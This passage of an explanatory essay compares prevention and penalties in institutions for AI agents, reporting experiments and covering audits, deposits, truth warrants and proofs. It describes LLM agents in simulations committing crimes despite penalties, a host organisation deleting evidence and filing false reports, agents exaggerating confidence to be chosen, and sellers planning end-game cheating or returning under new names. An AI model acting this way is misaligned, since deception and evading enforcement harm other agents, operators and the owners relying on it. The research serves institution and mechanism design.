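| Penalties, witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Penalties, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

The software eliminated crime by refusing to carry it out, so the result is little evidence of how agents respond to incentives. Agents still had a motive to commit crimes, and across the first two studies the software refused 124 attempts in the eight towns that banned crime completely. When different rules allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one town used up their quota of intimidation and started punching instead. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much useful activity such refusals might block, and their software could not stop harm through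 permitted actions, such as misleading messages.

In the second study, towns with penalties had more crime than towns without enforcement. Deterrence seems to have failed completely there, but one agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. In the third study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and continued to offend. An agent's next crime after a penalty typically came one hour later.

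The other nine agents behaved differently. In the second study, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when proof depended on witnesses and 9 with the signed record. In the third study, however, their daily crime rate under the witness system was about the same as it had been without enforcement in the second. The signed record again did better, with 11 crimes compared with 28 under the witness system.

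This suggests that near-certain proof can deter AI agents that have no particular wish to offend. But the numbers are small, and because the instructions told agents how reliable proof was, the researchers could not separate the effect of actual proof from the effect of that statement.

### Crime still paid

Anchor's persistence does not show that a larger penalty would have failed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, while a proven report cost it 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, which made proof certain, the expected penalty was

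0.33 × 210 ≈ 69.

Witnesses proved intimidation only 48.6 per cent of the time, which reduced the expected penalty to about 34 points. This was less than the 80 points gained by intimidating others, so an agent that cared only about points would have continued to do it.

If proof were certain, agents would have had to report at least 38 per cent of crimes to make intimidation unprofitable. Alternatively, the operator could have raised the penalty to about 242 points. If proof depended on witnesses, agents would have had to report 78 per cent of crimes. Reporting was also risky, because in the third study offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported someone.

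A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor, whose profile gave it a reason to offend that had nothing to do with influence. But no penalty in the study satisfied the deterrence condition.

### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, agents could rely on an honest operator to refuse crimes and judge reports. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and let the one that included Anchor host the town. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. In a second set of runs, the host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents.

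Under the cheating host, Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, penalising an innocent agent each time. The victims, agents from the other two organisations, did not adapt. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling any of the host's agents.

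The researchers then removed the host's special powers. Each organisation kept its own copy of the records, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own approved it. The same attempts to cheat now produced no crimes and no false convictions.

This result also follows from the rules, since the cheating organisation no longer had a say in its own agents' actions. But the rules gave it a veto over everyone else's, which it could have used to block its rivals' honest actions. The experiment did not include that form of cheating.

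Hyland-Wood and colleagues have a stake in these results because they designed the system they tested. They reduced the risk of bias by publishing their hypotheses before each study, reporting every run and releasing their data. The use of a single model and the large role of one agent limit the conclusions more than this potential bias does.

### What the studies compared

These studies are stronger evidence for prevention than for incentive compatibility. Refusing a crime, completing both sides of a trade and holding depositors to a promise all remove the chance to defect, but none makes honesty the best choice for an agent that still has that chance. Incentives mattered earlier in the marketplace and the bank, when agents had to choose whether to delegate or commit. An honest trader gave up nothing by delegating except the option to cheat. The contracts in the four dilemmas come closer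 to incentive compatibility, but required software that observed every action.

The scores are also weaker evidence against punishment than they appear. The town's penalties were too small to outweigh the gain from intimidation. The marketplace's regulator let agents defect in two trades out of five without consequences, as long as they did not keep cheating the same partner. The marketplace's court imposed the same 5-point penalty however much a defector had taken, and Ng and Shen report that defectors rarely faced it. By contrast, the larger fines and constant monitoring in the two-firm market described earlier greatly reduced collusion.

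*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* more closely compares penalising lies with removing the motive for them. Each AI agent in a group of six produced a piece of work and reported its confidence that the work was useful. The operator used the two contributions with the highest reported confidence, and agents benefited from being chosen.

Without a penalty, 96 per cent of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating did so. A penalty for inaccurate reports reduced this to 52 per cent. The penalty grew with the square of the error, so a small lie drew only a small penalty. If being chosen is worth $1 and the penalty is $20 times the square of the exaggeration, an agent that reports 70 per cent confidence instead of 60 per cent pays 20 cents on average and gains $1. Raising the penalty does not fully solve the problem, because an agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny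 lie to be chosen.

The alternative was to deduct the value of being chosen from an agent's payment, so that the agent gained nothing from being chosen. The operator still rewarded accurate reports, by randomly checking whether the work had turned out to be useful. If it checked one contribution in ten, it multiplied the reward by ten to keep the average reward the same. Honest reporting was then an agent's best choice on average, whatever the other agents reported.

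In this part of the experiment, a calculator showed agents the expected payoff from each possible report. With the penalty alone, agents' reports put them on the wrong side of the cutoff 75 per cent of the time. This was more often than without the calculator, perhaps because the calculator helped them see that lying raised their expected payoff. The figure fell to 2.1 per cent when the operator deducted the value of being chosen, and to 0.8 per cent when the operator also charged agents for the loss they caused others, as in the VCG mechanism. However, the simpler version selected exactly the right contributions, meaning those that honest reports would have selected, 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for the VCG version.

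Removing the motive did better in the comparison, but the operator had to know exactly what being chosen was worth to each agent. If the operator deducted too little, an agent near the cutoff would again have a reason to exaggerate.

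## When should an institution use one strategy, the other or both?

Many operators don't know what each agent could gain by cheating, and some have to guard against harm that no payment can compensate for. Designers can use the questions in the table, which are based on the comparison so far. The answers may differ between rules within one institution.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
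| Can the operator price the outcome? | Build the price into the rules so that cheating gains nothing | Use a rule without payments, such as max-min sharing, or rely on checks |
| Can anyone observe the defection, even afterwards? | Penalties can work | Remove the motive |
| Can the operator undo the harm? | Audit a sample afterwards | Check before the action takes effect |
| Can a penalty reach the agent or its owner? | Fine or suspend offenders | Take a deposit first, or block the action |
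| Do nearly all agents respond to penalties? | Rare audits with large penalties are enough | Block the action or check every case |

When a rule leaves agents nothing to gain from one kind of cheating, the other questions become less important, but only for that kind. For example, max-min sharing gives agents no reason to exaggerate their needs, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading another agent's files.

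When the answers conflict, the institution should usually give most weight to whether the harm can be undone. If a purchasing agent orders from the wrong supplier, its owner can return the goods and pay a fine, but no fine can make confidential records secret again after the agent has published them. When harm can be neither recognised in advance nor undone, the operator can only limit how much any agent can do, for example by giving it access to fewer records.

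A fine on the owner can work even if the AI agent itself ignores penalties, because the owner can change the agent's instructions or replace it. But the owner does this after the first offence, so the fine is little help when a single offence would be a disaster.

### What a few undeterred agents cost

Suppose an operator handles 1,000 transactions a day, each from a different agent. Checking a transaction before it takes effect costs $1 and always stops a defection, so checking them all costs $1,000. The operator could instead audit a random tenth of them afterwards at $5 each, or $500 in total. The fine for defecting is large enough to deter every agent that responds to penalties. The remaining agents defect, and each defection does $100 of irreversible harm.

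If a share u of the agents ignores penalties, audits and harm together cost

500 + 100,000u.

This equals $1,000 when u is 0.5 per cent, or five agents in 1,000. Auditing is cheaper, at $700, if only two agents ignore penalties, but it costs $2,500 if 20 do.

The result depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If the operator could recover $90 of every $100 lost, for example by reversing payments, auditing would be cheaper as long as fewer than 5 per cent of agents ignored penalties.

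An operator may find it hard to tell whether the share of agents that ignore penalties is below a limit as low as 0.5 per cent. If the share were 1 per cent, a trial with 200 agents would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. The share can also change suddenly when many agents run on the same AI model, since one update could affect them all.

Using both methods can be cheaper than using either alone. Suppose 1 per cent of agents ignore penalties, and the operator knows that 100 of the transactions could each do $910 of harm while the other 900 could each do only $10. The average potential harm is still $100, so checking every transaction in advance costs $1,000 and auditing a tenth costs $1,500 including the harm. If the operator checks the 100 dangerous transactions in advance and audits a tenth of the rest, it spends $550 and suffers $90 of harm on average, for a total of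 $640.

### Deposits

A deposit ensures that an institution can penalise an agent that is poor, anonymous or about to leave. Proof-of-stake blockchains such as Ethereum, which are shared transaction records with no central operator, depend on deposits. Computers called *validators* approve new entries, and each validator's owner must lock up a deposit in the network's currency. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the record, anyone can submit the two signatures as proof. The network then automatically destroys part of the deposit and expels the validator.

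A validator's contradictory signatures prove what it did, so no judge has to weigh evidence and a false accusation cannot succeed. But the signatures don't show why it happened, so an owner who runs the same validator on two machines by mistake is penalised too. Other misconduct leaves no such proof. For example, a validator that quietly leaves out a rival's transactions signs nothing contradictory.

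Deposits also tie up money. Depositing the $320 fine that deters C on the shared processor would cost an honest C about four cents a night in lost interest, at 5 per cent a year. This is cheap for an agent that has $320, but the requirement excludes an agent that has only $20.

### Truth warrants

A seller can also stake money on a single claim. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all copies of GPT-4o. A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers learned a product's quality only after paying, so a seller could make $6 by passing off a poor product as good, compared with $4 by selling a good one.

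In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a *truth warrant* to a product by placing money in *escrow*, where the platform held it until the sale was settled. A seller who advertised a product as good put $8 in escrow. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the $8 if it was false. An unchallenged lie earned the seller $6, so a seller who was caught lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p is above one quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge false claims, because each challenge gains them $7.

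The table shows averages from five runs of ten rounds each.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |

Warrants combine a penalty for dishonesty with an incentive for honest sellers to show that they are honest. A warrant costs an honest seller nothing because the platform returns the money held in escrow, whereas a dishonest seller expects to lose it. If buyers refuse to buy expensive products without a warrant, honest sellers will offer one and dishonest sellers will not find it worthwhile to copy them.

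The penalty also takes effect in the same round as the lie. When Lei and colleagues questioned sellers in the market that had only ratings, every seller showed signs of planning to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and in 63 per cent of cases sellers showed an interest in returning under a new name. A seller can't use either plan to escape a penalty it has already put in escrow.

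However, the sellers were not simply following their incentives. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product, with or without a warrant. The most profitable strategy in either market was therefore to sell only poor products, claim they were good and never attach a warrant. Yet even without warrants, sellers cheated in only about 13 per cent of sales. They may have expected buyers to be more selective, since their instructions warned that some products might not sell.

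Sellers also received messages about rising platform fees, debts or a price war, while the actual payoffs stayed the same. With warrants, they passed off an average of zero poor products after the message about fees, one after the message about debts and eight after the message about a price war. Without warrants, the average was between seven and ten in all three cases. Warrants therefore did little to reduce cheating under the threat of a price war, but results varied so much between the five runs that this may be due to chance.

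### Checking only the claims that could win

Audits can also make honesty a dominant strategy without any payments. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best way to allocate one item among several agents when the operator can check claims at a cost but cannot charge for the item. A funding agency choosing between researchers is in this position, as is an operator whose agents spend their owners' money freely, because their high bids reveal little.

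Suppose A and B both want a processor slot. The value of each agent's work to the institution is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $12, and a check costs $1.50 and always reveals the true value. The operator makes A the *favoured agent* and sets a threshold of $6. If B claims $6 or less, A gets the slot without a check. If B claims more, the operator checks the agent with the higher claim and gives it the slot if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the operator checks the other agent and gives it the slot only if its own claim is true.

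Neither agent can gain by lying. If B's work is worth $4, B cannot win the slot by claiming $8, because the operator always checks B's claim before giving it the slot. If B claims $6 or less, A gets the slot whatever A claims. If B claims more than $6, A can win only with a claim that passes a check. An agent caught lying loses only the slot, so the arrangement works even if the operator cannot impose fines.

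The threshold is the point at which a check pays for itself. If B's work is worth exactly $6, giving the slot to A unchecked produces $6 on average. Choosing the better of the two would produce $7.50, but the check would use up the extra $1.50. With this threshold, the operator checks someone on half of the nights and averages $7 after costs, compared with $6.50 from checking the higher claim every night and $6 from drawing lots.

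The drawback of this saving is that A gets the slot even when its work is worth $1 and B's is worth $5. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that, other things being equal, the operator should favour an agent that is expensive to check or likely to have valuable work. As in the audit schemes described earlier, the operator must also keep making checks that almost always confirm that an agent was truthful.

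Sometimes the operator can check a claim only after handing over the item, and can take back only part of the benefit. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, found that the best rule in this case, when there are many agents, is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a threshold and some of those who don't, then draw lots. Agents below the threshold have less to gain from lying because they can also win by being honest.

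Selective checks can also set each agent's reward when there is no single item to give out. In Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, agents report a score between 0 and 1 and receive that score as a grade or payment. The operator sets a floor, pays it to everyone who reports less, and audits each higher claim with probability

(claim − floor) ÷ claim.

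An agent caught lying gets nothing. With a floor of 0.6, the operator audits a quarter of claims of 0.8, so an agent that falsely claims 0.8 gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 on average. An honest agent never gets less than 0.6, whatever the others report.

Meir and colleagues apply this to American income tax figures from 2013, treating the share of income a taxpayer may keep as the score. A floor of 60 per cent lets the authority collect the correct tax from everyone by auditing 30 per cent of taxpayers. A floor of 75 per cent, which caps the tax rate at 25 per cent, reduces audits to 14.6 per cent, but taxpayers then keep, on average, about 0.3 per cent of income that they owe in tax. Accepting a small, known error can therefore greatly reduce the number of audits, but the whole error benefits the taxpayers who owe the highest rates.

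### Proof of fraud or proof of correctness

When one party runs a program for others, the others need a reason to trust the result without repeating all the work. They can accept the result unless, within a set time, someone presents a *fraud proof*, which shows that it is wrong. The party that submitted the result then loses a deposit, which deters wrong results. Alternatively, they can prevent wrong results from being accepted by first requiring a *validity proof*, which shows that the program ran correctly.

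Base, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it, has used both strategies. It began with fraud proofs, and users had to wait at least seven days to withdraw money so that challengers had time to dispute false results. A single dispute could take dozens of transactions and, if fought to the end, require hundreds of ether (Ethereum's currency) in deposits. If honest challengers ran out of money, a false result could stand.

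According to the tracking site L2BEAT, Base switched on 26 May 2026 to a system that requires a proof for every result. The proof can come from secure hardware that runs the program and signs the result, or from a mathematical method known as a *zero-knowledge (ZK) proof*. The hardware is cheap to use, but users must trust its maker and the company that hosts it. The last column of the table shows what the wait would cost a user who withdraws $10,000 and could otherwise earn 5 per cent interest a year.

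| Evidence required | Minimum wait | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None unless someone challenges the result (old system) | 7 days | $9.59 |
| Hardware or ZK proof | 5 days | $6.85 |
| Both proofs | 1 day | $1.37 |

The five-day wait was seven days until 25 June 2026, when an upgrade described in Base's documentation shortened it.

A validity proof system without flaws would leave no dishonest action to punish, so it would not need deposits. A flaw, however, could let a false result through. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports the foundation's warning that attackers could use such a flaw to rewrite a blockchain's records. Base therefore keeps a delay so that it can detect and disable a faulty prover. It also keeps deposits, and anyone who uses a ZK proof to overturn a false hardware-backed result can claim the deposit behind it. If two ZK proofs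 contradict each other, the system automatically stops accepting proofs of that kind.

ZK proofs have become much cheaper. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time to prove a block of Ethereum transactions has fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost 45-fold. But ZK proofs are not yet cheap enough for everyday use on Base. *Base targets June 25 mainnet launch for Beryl upgrade* (The Block) reports that users rarely get the one-day wait because the ZK proof is still costly to generate.

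### When AI makes checks cheaper

AI is also reducing the work needed to prove that a program is safe before anyone runs it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

An institution can accept a proof from an agent whose motives it doesn't know, because a small program can check every step. The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) have far more lines than a person could review, but they can be checked this way, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes proofs an especially good task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to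 try again.

AI can make audits cheaper too, by reading records that people would otherwise have to examine. Suppose AI halves the cost of both advance checks and audits in the earlier example. Checking every transaction then costs $500 and auditing a tenth costs $250. Each undeterred defection still does $100 of harm, so checking everything is now worthwhile once 0.25 per cent of agents ignore penalties, instead of 0.5 per cent. Prevention therefore becomes worthwhile in more cases even when both methods become cheaper at the same rate. If only audits became cheaper, it would be worthwhile in fewer.

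AI may also increase the harm that an undeterred agent can do. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software, which is another reason to remove them in advance.

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and describing the program accurately. For example, an agent could prove that its code never spends more than $500, but this would not show that it bought what its owner wanted. Where nobody can define good behaviour precisely enough to prove it, the institution still has to rely on incentives, or on people noticing and reporting bad results.
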